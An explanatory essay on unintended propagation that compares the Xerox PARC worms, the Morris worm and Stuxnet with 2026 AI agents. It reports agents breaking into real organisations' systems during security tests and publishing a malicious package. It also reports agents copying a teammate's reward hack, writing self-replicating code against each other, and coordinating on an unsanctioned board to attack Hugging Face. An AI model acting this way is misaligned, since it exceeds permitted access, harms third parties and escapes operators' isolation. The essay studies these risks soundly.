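# Does greater agent capability make unintended propagation rarer or more common?

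## Self-spreading programs, intended scope and the two opposing answers

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Since the 1980s, several worms have spread well beyond the machines their makers had in mind. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or web browser, to pursue a task over many steps with little human input. In 2026, some agents broke into or ran code on computers unrelated to their assignments. Unintended propagation is the spread of a program, or of an agent's actions, to systems that its maker or operator did not mean it to touch. Whether greater capability makes this rarer or more common is an open question, with a reasonable argument on each side.

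### The worms at Xerox PARC

The first programs called worms were designed to put idle computers to work. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an experiment at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many stood idle at night. A worm consisted of segments, one per machine. In the simplest design, each segment carried a number specifying how many machines the whole worm should occupy. The segments sent one another status reports. When one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed, looked for an idle machine and loaded a fresh copy of the program there. Shoch and Hupp used worms to run real applications, including an alarm clock that telephoned its user and a test of the network hardware that involved up to 120 machines.

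The idea had a precedent on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A demonstration program called Creeper moved itself from machine to machine, and a later version also copied itself. A companion program called Reaper searched the network for the copies and logged them out.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines at PARC, only to exercise its control mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of Alto computers had crashed. If someone restarted a machine's usual idle-time program, the worm soon took over the machine and crashed it again. They guessed that one copy of the worm had been corrupted in transit, so every new segment crashed as it started. The worm therefore stayed below its target number of segments, and the surviving segments kept looking for more machines. Some of the computers were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency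 stop out of an "ill-formed but very real concern" that something like this might happen, and they now sent a special packet over the network telling every segment to quit. This stopped the worm, but about 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

This episode illustrates most of the subject's terms. The intended scope, meaning the systems and effects that the maker or operator of a program or agent intended, was a handful of idle machines. The number inside each segment was a scope limit, which is a rule inside a program, or an instruction to an agent, meant to keep it within the intended scope. If the researchers' guess is right, the limit failed because crashed segments did not count towards it. A barrier is an outside obstacle to spread, such as network isolation, that works whether or not the program or agent follows its rules. The Altos had one, since nothing on the network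 could seize a machine from a program already running on it, and the machine had to accept a request to restart. The stop packet was a kill switch, a condition or signal that makes a spreading program stop.

The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the damage, as distinct from the part that spreads it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives the example of ransomware, whose payload is the tool that encrypts the victim's files. The overnight worm had no payload, and its spreading mechanism caused every crash.

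Shoch and Hupp's next steps are some evidence that experience helps. They identified several ways a worm could grow by mistake. For instance, if somebody disconnected the network between the two segments of a worm, each segment would treat the other as lost and start a replacement, so there were two worms when the connection came back. They made the segments exchange more information, had a segment shut itself down if it repeatedly received nothing from the others, and wrote a separate "worm watcher" that could shrink or stop any worm that grew past certain limits. After the initial test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month. Conditions were favorable, though, because Shoch and Hupp worked in the same building as the machines and had the cooperation of the people who used them.

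### Copies, effects and conduct

Code is the most familiar thing to spread beyond its intended scope. The Morris worm of 1988 made far more copies of itself than its design could control, and the copies themselves overloaded the machines. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also spread widely, but strict conditions in its code kept the physical damage narrow. Two outbreaks in 2017 did widespread harm as well. NotPetya's design was meant to limit the damage to Ukraine, as Halstead and Righetti note, yet it did severe harm around the world. WannaCry encrypted files on the machines it infected until an accidental kill switch halted it after seven hours. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents with conflicting orders about a shared server that wrote self-replicating code and used it against one another, though nobody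 had asked them to write it.

Harmful effects can extend beyond the intended scope without a self-copying program. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed four incidents in which a single instance of Claude, working alone, gained access to real organisations' systems during a security test. In the incident closest to code spreading, the model published a malicious software package. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so it was online.

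Agents can pick up behaviour from one another without copying any code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automated tests was faulty. Only a cheat could pass that test, and the instructions forbade cheating. The agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every cheater had written original code, so the agents were following an example, or perhaps taking it as permission. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and when the networks moved on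 to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Cheating on a faulty test affects no outside system, but an attack on one can gather participants in a similar way. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Both the agents' conduct and its effects therefore spread beyond their intended scope.

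### What "more common" can mean

"More common" might refer to the rate per task, the total number of events, or the number of systems reached per event. These are linked by simple arithmetic:

systems reached = number of tasks × events per task × systems reached per event

Capability could push one of these factors down and another up, so an argument about one of them does not settle the others.

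The rate per task is hard to estimate because it depends on which tasks are counted. The Claude incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among transcripts that the first review had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then searched some 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. This rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first, but hardly any of the difference comes from how the models behave. An initial scan of the larger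 set for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

This is why capability, what a maker or an agent can do, must be distinguished from propensity, what an agent tends to do when it has the ability and the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the study of propensities as research into how often and why AI systems use capabilities that undermine human control. To measure propensity, a tester has to supply the opportunity. Anthropic did this with an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The rates of one in 23,500 and 80% can both be accurate for much the same behaviour, because the first also reflects how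 rarely a real opportunity arose.

Unintended propagation can become more common even if agents spread in a smaller share of the cases where they have the opportunity. If that share drops from 80% to 30%, the total still rises when such opportunities become more than about 2.7 times as frequent. The number of tasks matters a good deal because organisations are giving agents more work.

Reach per event varies even more. One Claude run put code on 15 outside systems. Another scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, so its reach is 9,000 or one, depending on whether scanning counts. The Morris worm was released once and hit at least one in twenty of the computers then on the internet, but in a count of events it would count the same as either Claude run.

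### The two answers

One answer is that unintended propagation becomes rarer as makers and agents become more capable. A skilled maker chooses targets precisely, tests the program before releasing it, and makes fewer of the mistakes that let a worm escape. A skilled agent is better at recognizing when a machine is outside its task and when to stop. The later history of the PARC worms fits this view. So does one result from Anthropic's shared-server test, where the newest model, Mythos 5, nearly always ended the conflict in a truce and two older models usually did not.

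The opposing answer is that greater capability makes unintended propagation more common. An agent pursuing a goal can treat a limit as one more obstacle, and more capable agents are better at getting past obstacles. Anthropic observes that more capable models can work for longer partly because they resolve blockers on their own more often. People then trust them with longer tasks and wider access, which creates more occasions for something to go wrong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general version of the argument, that a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to acquire resources and resist interference because doing so helps with almost any objective.

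Until recently there was little good evidence for that general version. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. Two of the studies covered autonomous replication, and they pointed in opposite directions. None of the 19 did well on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment. The 2026 incidents partly address that problem because they involved real systems, but they support a narrower claim than that agents have a drive for resources. Anthropic found no sign in its own cases of any goal beyond the assigned exercise. The second answer doesn't require such a drive, since an agent that pushes too hard at its assigned task can also end up on somebody else's computer.

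### Where a worm's maker and an agent differ

Reports of a worm outbreak and of an agent's break-in can look alike, but the judgement about scope happens at different times. For a worm, it comes before release. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, points out that the 1988 program tried to limit reinfection on each machine but not the total number of infections, and could not trace or control its own progress. Its author therefore had to make any judgement about scope before he released it. Shoch and Hupp could still intervene after releasing theirs, but the decision to send the stop packet was a human one. Halstead and Righetti consider only traditional worms of this kind, which "cannot agentically change their code after release".

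An agent makes such judgements during the run. In Anthropic's four incidents, the prompts described a target machine and said there was no internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope. The models had to infer the boundary from what they came across. An internal research model broke into a company's application, but stopped when it realised the account it had reached was unrelated to the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on.

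The research model may have stopped by luck. Anthropic used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often with the evidence changed, to see whether it acts differently. In most of the reruns, the model went on attacking. Investigators cannot rerun the Morris worm's outbreak, which happened once, in one set of conditions. Because each worm release has only one outcome, it is risky to infer much from it about the maker's skill. With an agent, researchers can in principle measure how often it behaves a certain way.

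The evidence of intent also differs between worms and agents. Orman writes that the true purpose of the Morris worm is unknown and infers a likely one from the code. An agent's instructions usually survive, as does much of its written reasoning, although that reasoning is an imperfect guide to why the agent acted.

Worms and agents also differ in whose capability is at issue. A more skilful worm writer can improve the targeting, the scope limit and the kill switch together, because one person or team builds all three. With agents, the model supplies the skill, while the people who run it write the instructions and set up the barriers. In the Claude tests, a third party had misconfigured the environment and left internet access open. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Greater model capability does not close such a gap beforehand. A more capable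 model may be better at noticing the gap, but what it does next depends on its propensity.

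## The Morris worm of 1988: a limit that was too weak

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, wrote the worm alone, so he was responsible for its reach, its scope limit and the mistake in that limit. He released it on the evening of 2 November 1988, and by the next morning it had crippled computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres across the United States.

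### What Morris intended

The most authoritative account of Morris's aims is in *United States v. Morris* (1991), the opinion in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction. He wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had discovered. He designed the worm to spread across a national network while using so little computing time that nobody would notice. He meant it to reach a great many computers, but he did not intend so many copies to build up on each one.

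The code supports some of this. Eugene Spafford, who had helped analyse the worm at Purdue University, reviewed it in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003). The worm contained no instructions to damage a system, though Morris evidently had the skill to write some. It also had no way to stop its own spread, and starting it required a complicated command. Spafford therefore thinks Morris probably didn't release it by accident or intend it to stay local.

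In *A Tour of the Worm*, Donn Seeley of the University of Utah found evidence both for and against an accidental release. Careless bugs suggest that a development version may have got loose before Morris had finished testing it. But the worm had elaborate defences against detection and study, and Morris launched it from a machine at MIT that was open to outside users. According to the Second Circuit, he chose MIT to hide that the worm came from Cornell.

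His motive is much less clear. Spafford still called it a mystery in 2003, though he thought Morris's later conduct tended to support his claim of benign intent. Morris argued at trial that he had intended no damage, so the Second Circuit's account of his goal may be partly based on his own. Cornell's commission of inquiry had less evidence because Morris refused to be interviewed. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* reported that the commission could only speculate, and that it suggested "unfocused intellectual meanderings" without any explicit purpose. PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* found no sign that Morris has spoken publicly about the worm since the trial.

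### The one-in-seven rule

Morris built a limit into the worm. Several copies on one computer would make it easier to detect and could eventually crash the machine, so the worm checked whether a copy was already there and did not duplicate itself if the answer was "yes". Morris then worried that administrators would keep the worm out by programming their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he made it ignore a "yes" one time in seven.

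The Second Circuit describes the rule as the worm duplicating itself every seventh time it received a "yes". In the code, each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, and no other copy could then make it quit. Spafford calls the copies that skipped it "immortal". The average is one in seven under either description.

Suppose that one copy is already running on a machine and the worm reaches it n more times. If the check works perfectly apart from the rule, then on average:

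copies running = 1 + n/7

Seventy more arrivals therefore add about ten copies. The rule makes copies build up seven times more slowly than they would with no check, but the total keeps rising for as long as new copies arrive.

Morris was relying on restarts to clear the copies away. Shutting a computer down killed the worm on it, which the Second Circuit says typically happened every week or two. If the worm reached a machine once a day, the machine would gain no more than about one extra copy between weekly restarts. The actual rate was far higher. In Spafford's chronology, a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 attempts from computers at Cornell alone in seven and a half hours, or one every two minutes. If all of them had succeeded, the machine would have gained about 32 permanent copies overnight.

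### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats n as fixed, but it depended on how many copies were running elsewhere. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that disassembled the worm, points out that a machine with several copies spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to their number. Its neighbours then accumulated copies faster too, and sent more back. New copies also started with no record of which machines their parents had infected, so, as Seeley found, they kept trying to reinfect the parent's machine and one another's. Orman writes that at some organisations, attempts seemed to grow with the square of the number of machines, because every machine was attacking every other.

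The formula also assumes that the check promptly removed the other six in seven copies. When two copies made contact, they chose one of the two effectively at random, and that copy set a flag to quit later. But a new copy ran the check only after trying to infect another machine, and a copy chosen to quit kept running until it had made some progress in guessing passwords. Seeley calculated that every copy ran for at least 15 minutes, even if it was immediately chosen to quit.

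Errors in the check made still more copies permanent. If anything went wrong while two copies were communicating, the new copy kept running and took no further part in population control. Eichin and Rochlis found that when several copies reached a clean machine within seconds of one another, only one could answer later checks, and the others permanently escaped the limit. A heavily loaded machine might also be too slow to complete the exchange in time, a fault Spafford reports as well, so the limit became weaker as the load rose.

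Spafford thinks the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, while Seeley treats it as one cause among several. Each could be right about a different part of the night. At any given time, all the copies from the last 15 minutes are still running. If copies arrive at a steady rate, it takes about 90 minutes for the permanent copies to outnumber the temporary ones from those 15 minutes. Slow exits would therefore have mattered more at first, and the rule more later. The University of Utah's main computer science machine became unusable only 77 minutes after infection, when it reached its limit of 100 active processes.

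### A warning that came too late

According to Eichin and Rochlis, logs at Cornell showed tests of one of the worm's methods of attack from 19 October. The worm ran on a Cornell machine just after 5 p.m. Eastern time on 2 November, perhaps as a final test. The time of its release at MIT is less certain, as Spafford gives about 6 p.m. Eastern and Seeley about 6 p.m. Pacific, three hours later. Their times for the first infection at the RAND Corporation in California also differ by about three hours. Eichin and Rochlis put that infection at about 9 p.m. Eastern, so Spafford may have copied some Pacific times without converting them. The worm reached a gateway at Berkeley at 10:04 p.m. Eastern, and Princeton's main machine crashed soon after midnight.

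Morris soon discovered that the worm was multiplying much faster than he had expected. Unlike the Xerox PARC worm, his had no kill switch, and he had made it hard for anyone else to stop. He phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list, with three steps for stopping the worm.

The message reached MIT at 5:59 a.m. on 5 November, more than 50 hours later. The Second Circuit blames the delay on a clogged network. Seeley says, more specifically, that administrators had shut down a gateway on the message's route to fight the worm. By the time the warning arrived, programmers at Berkeley and MIT had taken the worm apart and published fixes.

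The worm destroyed no files, but it did a lot of harm. At Utah, an administrator killed every copy on the main machine, but the load climbed past its earlier level within about 20 minutes, and the administrator shut the machine down. Elsewhere, people lost long-running jobs, and delayed email caused missed deadlines. Managers at one institution were so alarmed that they erased every disk that had been online. The Second Circuit puts the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Most machines were back on the network by 8 November, but monitors kept recording infection attempts until early December.

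### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Accounts of the worm often say that it infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. Eichin and Rochlis trace the number to an interview at MIT on the evening of 3 November. Two MIT staff members told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 host computers, and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. The 60,000 came from a talk at an engineering meeting the month before, and the 10% was "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that 6,000 was an extrapolation from MIT to the whole internet, but many wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

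eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* was still presenting the 10% guess as fact in 2001. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident*, written before the trial, had put the share of infected machines below 5%, or fewer than 3,000, but his 2003 paper gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000. Orman estimates at least 5%. Nobody systematically mapped the worm's progress, as Orman notes, so the true number is unknown.

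### Carelessness or foresight

There is a strong case that Morris was careless. His limit could handle about one arrival a day, while the Chicago machine logged attempts at a rate of about 720 a day. The tests in the Cornell logs were of a way into other machines, and there is no record that he measured how often the worm would return to the same one. He could not have looked this up, because nobody then knew how fast a worm could spread between internet systems, but he could have tried the worm on a few machines of his own. The MIT team did this during the outbreak, using two workstations and a monitoring computer, all separated from the main network by a bridge. Such a small test would have missed the feedback between many machines, but it could have revealed that copies of the worm were slow to exit.

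Yet Morris wrote the one-in-seven rule because he anticipated the false "yes". A programmer who gave no thought to defenders would have left the rule out, and the worm would then have lacked what Spafford considers the most likely cause of the overload. Morris's worry was reasonable, since during the outbreak somebody suggested turning on the worm's quit flag from outside, which is close to the trick he had feared. Eichin and Rochlis judged that this did almost nothing to stop the worm, because copies kept working for some time after the flag was on.

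These explanations are compatible. Morris weakened the limit because he foresaw false answers, and he weakened it so much because he didn't know how often copies would arrive. If the worm ignores a "yes" one time in k, a machine gains n/k permanent copies from n arrivals, and a machine that always gives a false "yes" keeps the worm out for k arrivals on average. At the Chicago rate, Morris's choice of k = 7 would have got the worm past a false "yes" in about 14 minutes and added 32 copies by morning. With k = 100, it would have taken about three hours and 20 minutes and added two copies. These figures are rough, partly because fewer copies would have meant fewer attempts, but they suggest that Morris could have defeated the false "yes" without such a build-up of permanent copies.

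Seeley raises a less charitable possibility, that the population controls were "anemic by design". On this view, Morris accepted a weak limit because he wanted the worm to spread as fast as it could without attracting attention. He would then have misjudged only how much it could spread unnoticed. In either case, he was good at getting the worm into machines, which raised n, but bad at predicting what would happen when it kept reinfecting them.

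### The conviction and the question of intent

A jury found Morris guilty on 22 January 1990 of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The relevant provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorization and thereby damages information or prevents authorized use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. Under that reading, prosecutors had to prove he meant to stop people from using their computers.

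The Second Circuit disagreed. In the 1984 version of the law, Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" only before the access. A Senate report explained that Congress wanted to protect people who opened somebody else's files by accident, which is a concern about access. The judges acknowledged that some remarks in the legislative history favoured Morris, but held that the intent requirement did not extend to the damage.

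Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this as well, because he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account. His attempt to limit the worm was no defence, because prosecutors had to prove that he meant to get into the machines, but not that he meant to overload them.

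## Stuxnet: strict limits and wide spread

Unlike Morris, the makers of Stuxnet had a team of specialists, a replica of their target to practise on and an informant inside the real one. They also coded several limits on the worm's spread, but it still reached about 100,000 computers. This makes Stuxnet the strongest historical test of whether skill keeps a worm within its intended scope.

Stuxnet's target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where small industrial computers made by Siemens, called controllers, ran thousands of centrifuges. The plant kept its controllers off the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm in. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in June 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm. D'Ascanio (2015) reprints much of the article in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a case study on the law of war. According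 to Sanger's unnamed sources, the developers borrowed centrifuges that Libya had given up, used them to build a replica of Natanz, and tested the worm there until the machines destroyed themselves.

The security company Symantec analyzed the code and estimated in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. The developers exploited four flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched, and used certificates stolen from two companies to make parts of the worm look legitimate. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported for Yahoo News that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence got into Natanz in 2007 by posing as a mechanic. He returned several times to record how the systems were set up, and the developers updated the code to match.

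### The limits in the code

Liam O Murchu, who co-wrote Symantec's dossier, told Computerworld in 2010 that the attackers clearly "did not want Stuxnet to spread very far". The code contained these limits:

- Each infected removable drive could infect three computers. Stuxnet then deleted its files from the drive.
- A computer could pass Stuxnet to removable drives only during the first 21 days of its own infection.
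- Stuxnet checked the date before installing itself, and would not do so after 24 June 2012. An earlier version had an end date of 4 July 2009.
- The payload acted only where it found equipment matching a detailed description of the target.

Accounts differ on what the 21-day limit covered. O Murchu told Computerworld that it applied to spreading across a network, but the later dossier applies it to removable drives. If the dossier is right, an infected computer could keep infecting its local network for much longer.

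None of these rules capped the total number of infections before the end date. Suppose that each infected computer passes the worm to d drives during its 21 days, and that each drive infects m new computers. Then:

new infections per infected computer = d × m, where m is at most 3

The outbreak grows whenever this number averages more than one. With d = 1 and m = 2, each round of infections is twice as large as the last even though every copy obeys both rules, so one infected computer becomes 8,191 after twelve rounds. Stuxnet also copied itself across local networks, which added to these infections. Morris's rule had a similar gap.

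The makers could also, in principle, have told many copies of the worm to stop, though not those on isolated machines. Infected computers with an internet connection reported to control servers, which could send them new code, and computers on the same local network passed updates to one another. The worm also contained a routine for removing itself. By 2011, Symantec had found no sign that the makers had sent any new code.

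### From one way of spreading to six

The earliest known version, which McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe in *Stuxnet 0.5*, was much more limited. Somebody had submitted it to a public malware-scanning service by November 2007. It spread only inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. It was barely a worm, because a person had to carry an infected file to another computer on a drive or send it by email.

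The table compares the four known versions, using McDonald and colleagues' list of spreading methods. It leaves out the channels that only updated existing copies.

| Version | Date | Ways to infect new computers | Method of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007 | 1 | Closing valves on the centrifuges |
| 1.001 | Compiled 22 June 2009 | 6 | Changing the centrifuges' speed |
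| 1.100 | Compiled 1 March 2010 | 6 | Changing the centrifuges' speed |
| 1.101 | Compiled 14 April 2010 | 6 | Changing the centrifuges' speed |

The biggest change came in June 2009, less than two weeks before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading. The new version could copy itself across a local network without anyone sharing a file. In March 2010 the makers added a way of spreading from removable drives that used one of the unpatched flaws and hid the worm's files from the drive's owner. The April version was almost the same, but it pushed back the date on which spreading by drive would stop.

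The attackers also changed how they got the worm into the plant. Zetter and Modderkolk write that the Dutch informant delivered the first version himself, either directly or by infecting an engineer's computer. For later versions, the attackers infected Iranian contractors that installed industrial control systems, and relied on their employees to carry the worm in unknowingly. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a passage that describes a contractor as a soft target with legitimate access to a hard one. Because contractors also have other customers, this route could spread the worm beyond the plant.

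### How far it spread

Symantec began monitoring traffic to the control servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen connections from more than 155 countries. The true total was probably higher. Computers without an internet connection never appeared in the data, and new infections in Iran stopped appearing on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked traffic to the servers.

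A second set of figures comes from logs in the worm itself, where each copy recorded the names of the computers it had passed through and the times. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 distinct samples, whose logs recorded about 12,000 infections, all traceable to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* extended this finding to all 100,000 infections, which is a reasonable guess, but the logs cover only about an eighth as many infections.

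Most of the traced spread came from one of the ten initial infections. The March 2010 version accounted for 69% of the 12,000 infections, or about 8,300, and the logs record only one initial infection with that version. The other nine initial infections led to an average of about 410 each.

Kaspersky, another security company, analysed more than 2,000 samples and identified the organisations in *Stuxnet* (2014). The March infection began on the 23rd at Behpajooh, an industrial automation company in Isfahan. On 24 April the worm spread from Behpajooh to a network that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, the largest steelmaker in Iran. Mobarakeh had connections with dozens of other businesses, and within two or three months the worm had spread to thousands of systems. By July this branch had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

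The attackers also infected Behpajooh in June 2009 and May 2010, and the worm hardly spread either time. The May infection is the more useful comparison because its code was nearly identical to the code used in March. Symantec suggests that the March infection may have started in a department with looser security, or that the small number of recovered samples distorts the picture. The May infection also had less time to spread, since it began only five weeks before the worm was discovered. Even so, the same attackers got very different results with much the same limits and the same first victim. The logs show no infection leaving two of the other companies, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed, and someone who had seen only those two cases might have concluded that the limits worked.

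### The supposed escape from Natanz

Sanger's sources told him that the worm was never supposed to leave Natanz. By their account, an error in the code let it spread to an engineer's computer that was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later went online elsewhere, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant. One official told President Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code. In an interview with Michigan Public (2012), Sanger said that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first assumed the worm came from outside.

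Specialists doubted this account almost at once. *NY Times Stuxnet Article* (Peterson, 2012) objected that Sanger had no named source or document, and that a worm with so many ways to spread was clearly not spreading by mistake. Peterson allowed that somebody might have added those methods later, or that senior officials hadn't understood what they would do. Ralph Langner, a control-systems security consultant who had analysed the payload, thought the story made little sense. It sounded to him as though one of the sources wanted to blame somebody else for a side effect the designers had failed to anticipate.

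The logs are better evidence than either side had in these exchanges. O Murchu wrote in a 2014 blog post, quoted by TechCentral.ie, that every sample Symantec had seen "originated outside of Natanz". Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, took this as a correction of the earlier stories. Langner (2011) had found Symantec's analysis plausible but couldn't check it without the data. Kaspersky's separate collection of samples has since provided some corroboration.

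O Murchu's statement is about where each chain of infections began, so on its own it doesn't rule out a copy that entered Natanz from a contractor and later came out again. But the branch responsible for most of the traced infections went from Behpajooh to the steelmaker and its partners, which explains the wide spread without any escape from the plant. Symantec also found that the worm's network methods worked only within local networks. An engineer's laptop could therefore have infected other computers in an office, but it could not have spread the worm across the world just by going online.

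So the press account is probably wrong about where the worm got out, but an error of some kind may still have caused the spread. Kaspersky blames "certain errors or design flaws", without saying which, and concludes that the attackers lost control. If the mistake was in the design, the attackers misjudged how many computers the worm would reach through the contractors' networks.

### Why the makers allowed more spread

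Roel Schouwenberg, a researcher at Kaspersky, offered another explanation to Computerworld in 2010. He guessed that the 2009 version had missed its target and that its makers, having already spent a lot of time and money, gambled on a version that would spread further and be easier to notice, rather than try the same thing and perhaps fail again. He thought they faced little risk, since nobody had claimed responsibility and their own infrastructure might not use Siemens controllers. O Murchu agreed this was possible but found no clear evidence for it in the code.

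Events at Natanz count somewhat against the details of this guess. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group whose report D'Ascanio also reprints, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. If Stuxnet broke them, the 2009 version had reached its target before the makers released the March version. Sanger's sources, however, date the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to the weeks after the worm's discovery in 2010. Schouwenberg's reasoning may better fit the earlier change from version 0.5, which Symantec had not yet identified when he spoke. McDonald and colleagues think the more aggressive spreading of later versions suggests that 0.5 had not fully achieved its makers' goals.

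Zetter and Modderkolk raise two further possibilities, which have opposite implications for the effect of capability. The attackers may have lost their access to Natanz when they stopped using the informant, and made the worm spread more widely to compensate. Or, as O Murchu suggested to them, the attackers may have become skilled enough to do without an informant. An informant could take the worm to one particular plant, but an automatic attack had to pass through many computers to find it. On this reading, greater skill let the attackers avoid putting their own people at risk, but caused the worm to infect more computers outside the plant.

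The makers' goal appears to have conflicted with the limits they wrote into the program. Symantec thought self-replication might have been necessary to find a suitable computer inside the plant, and that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere as a result. The contractors' computers were within the intended scope because the makers needed them as carriers, but an office in Belarus was not. A maker can foresee that a program will probably spread beyond its intended scope and still release it, and more skill at writing limits doesn't help if the maker decides to loosen them.

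### Damage that stayed near its target

The makers were much more successful at confining the sabotage. Later versions checked the model and communications hardware of the main type of controller they attacked before changing anything on it. They then looked for at least 33 frequency converter drives (devices that set motor speed) made by either a company in Tehran or one in Finland. After finding these, the payload monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running within a particular speed range. Version 0.5 was more specific, looking for equipment labels that matched the numbering of the centrifuge halls at Natanz and the arrangement of machines within them.

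On an ordinary office computer, these checks failed and the payload did nothing. Stuxnet also checked whether a computer already had a copy, so copies did not build up and overload it as those of the Morris worm had in 1988. Owners still had to find and remove a well-hidden program, but neither Symantec nor Kaspersky reports physical damage at any other site.

The checks were not perfect. Symantec found a second, apparently unfinished attack routine aimed at a different model of controller. If a controller of that model happened to have a data block with the same number as one the routine used, Stuxnet would overwrite three bytes of it and might disrupt the machinery. Symantec gave no example of this happening.

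The damage at the target is uncertain too. At a US congressional hearing in July 2025, the chairman said Stuxnet had "reportedly" destroyed 1,000 centrifuges (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Fully Operational*, 2026). Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* points out that outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The evidence that the makers confined the damage is therefore stronger than the evidence that they achieved their goal.

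A plausible reason why skill helped more with the payload than with the spread is that each copy could collect on the spot all the information it needed to decide whether to attack, and the makers knew in advance what to look for. To keep the whole outbreak small, the makers would have had to predict which companies shared networks and drives, or give the copies some way of counting themselves. A test on a replica of Natanz could show whether the payload recognised its target, but it could reveal very little about an Iranian steelmaker's business partners.

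### How the spread exposed the operation

On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm. Zetter and Modderkolk attribute the discovery to the worm's added ways of spreading, and Grooten attributes it to the wide spread that began at Behpajooh. Schneier (2012), in *Another Stuxnet Post*, published an objection that VirusBlokAda found the worm on computers it supported in Iran, so the worm's spread around the world had nothing to do with the discovery. That may be true of the infections abroad, but more infections within Iran made it more likely that one would be on a computer whose owner had called in an antivirus company.

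The history of version 0.5 also suggests a connection between spread and discovery. A copy had been in a public scanning service since November 2007, but no one had publicly identified the version when it passed its end date in July 2009. Its successors, which spread more aggressively, were discovered after about a year. Spread may not be the only reason they were found, because the 2010 versions also exploited a previously unknown Windows flaw that was bound to interest researchers, and VirusBlokAda's report was about that flaw.

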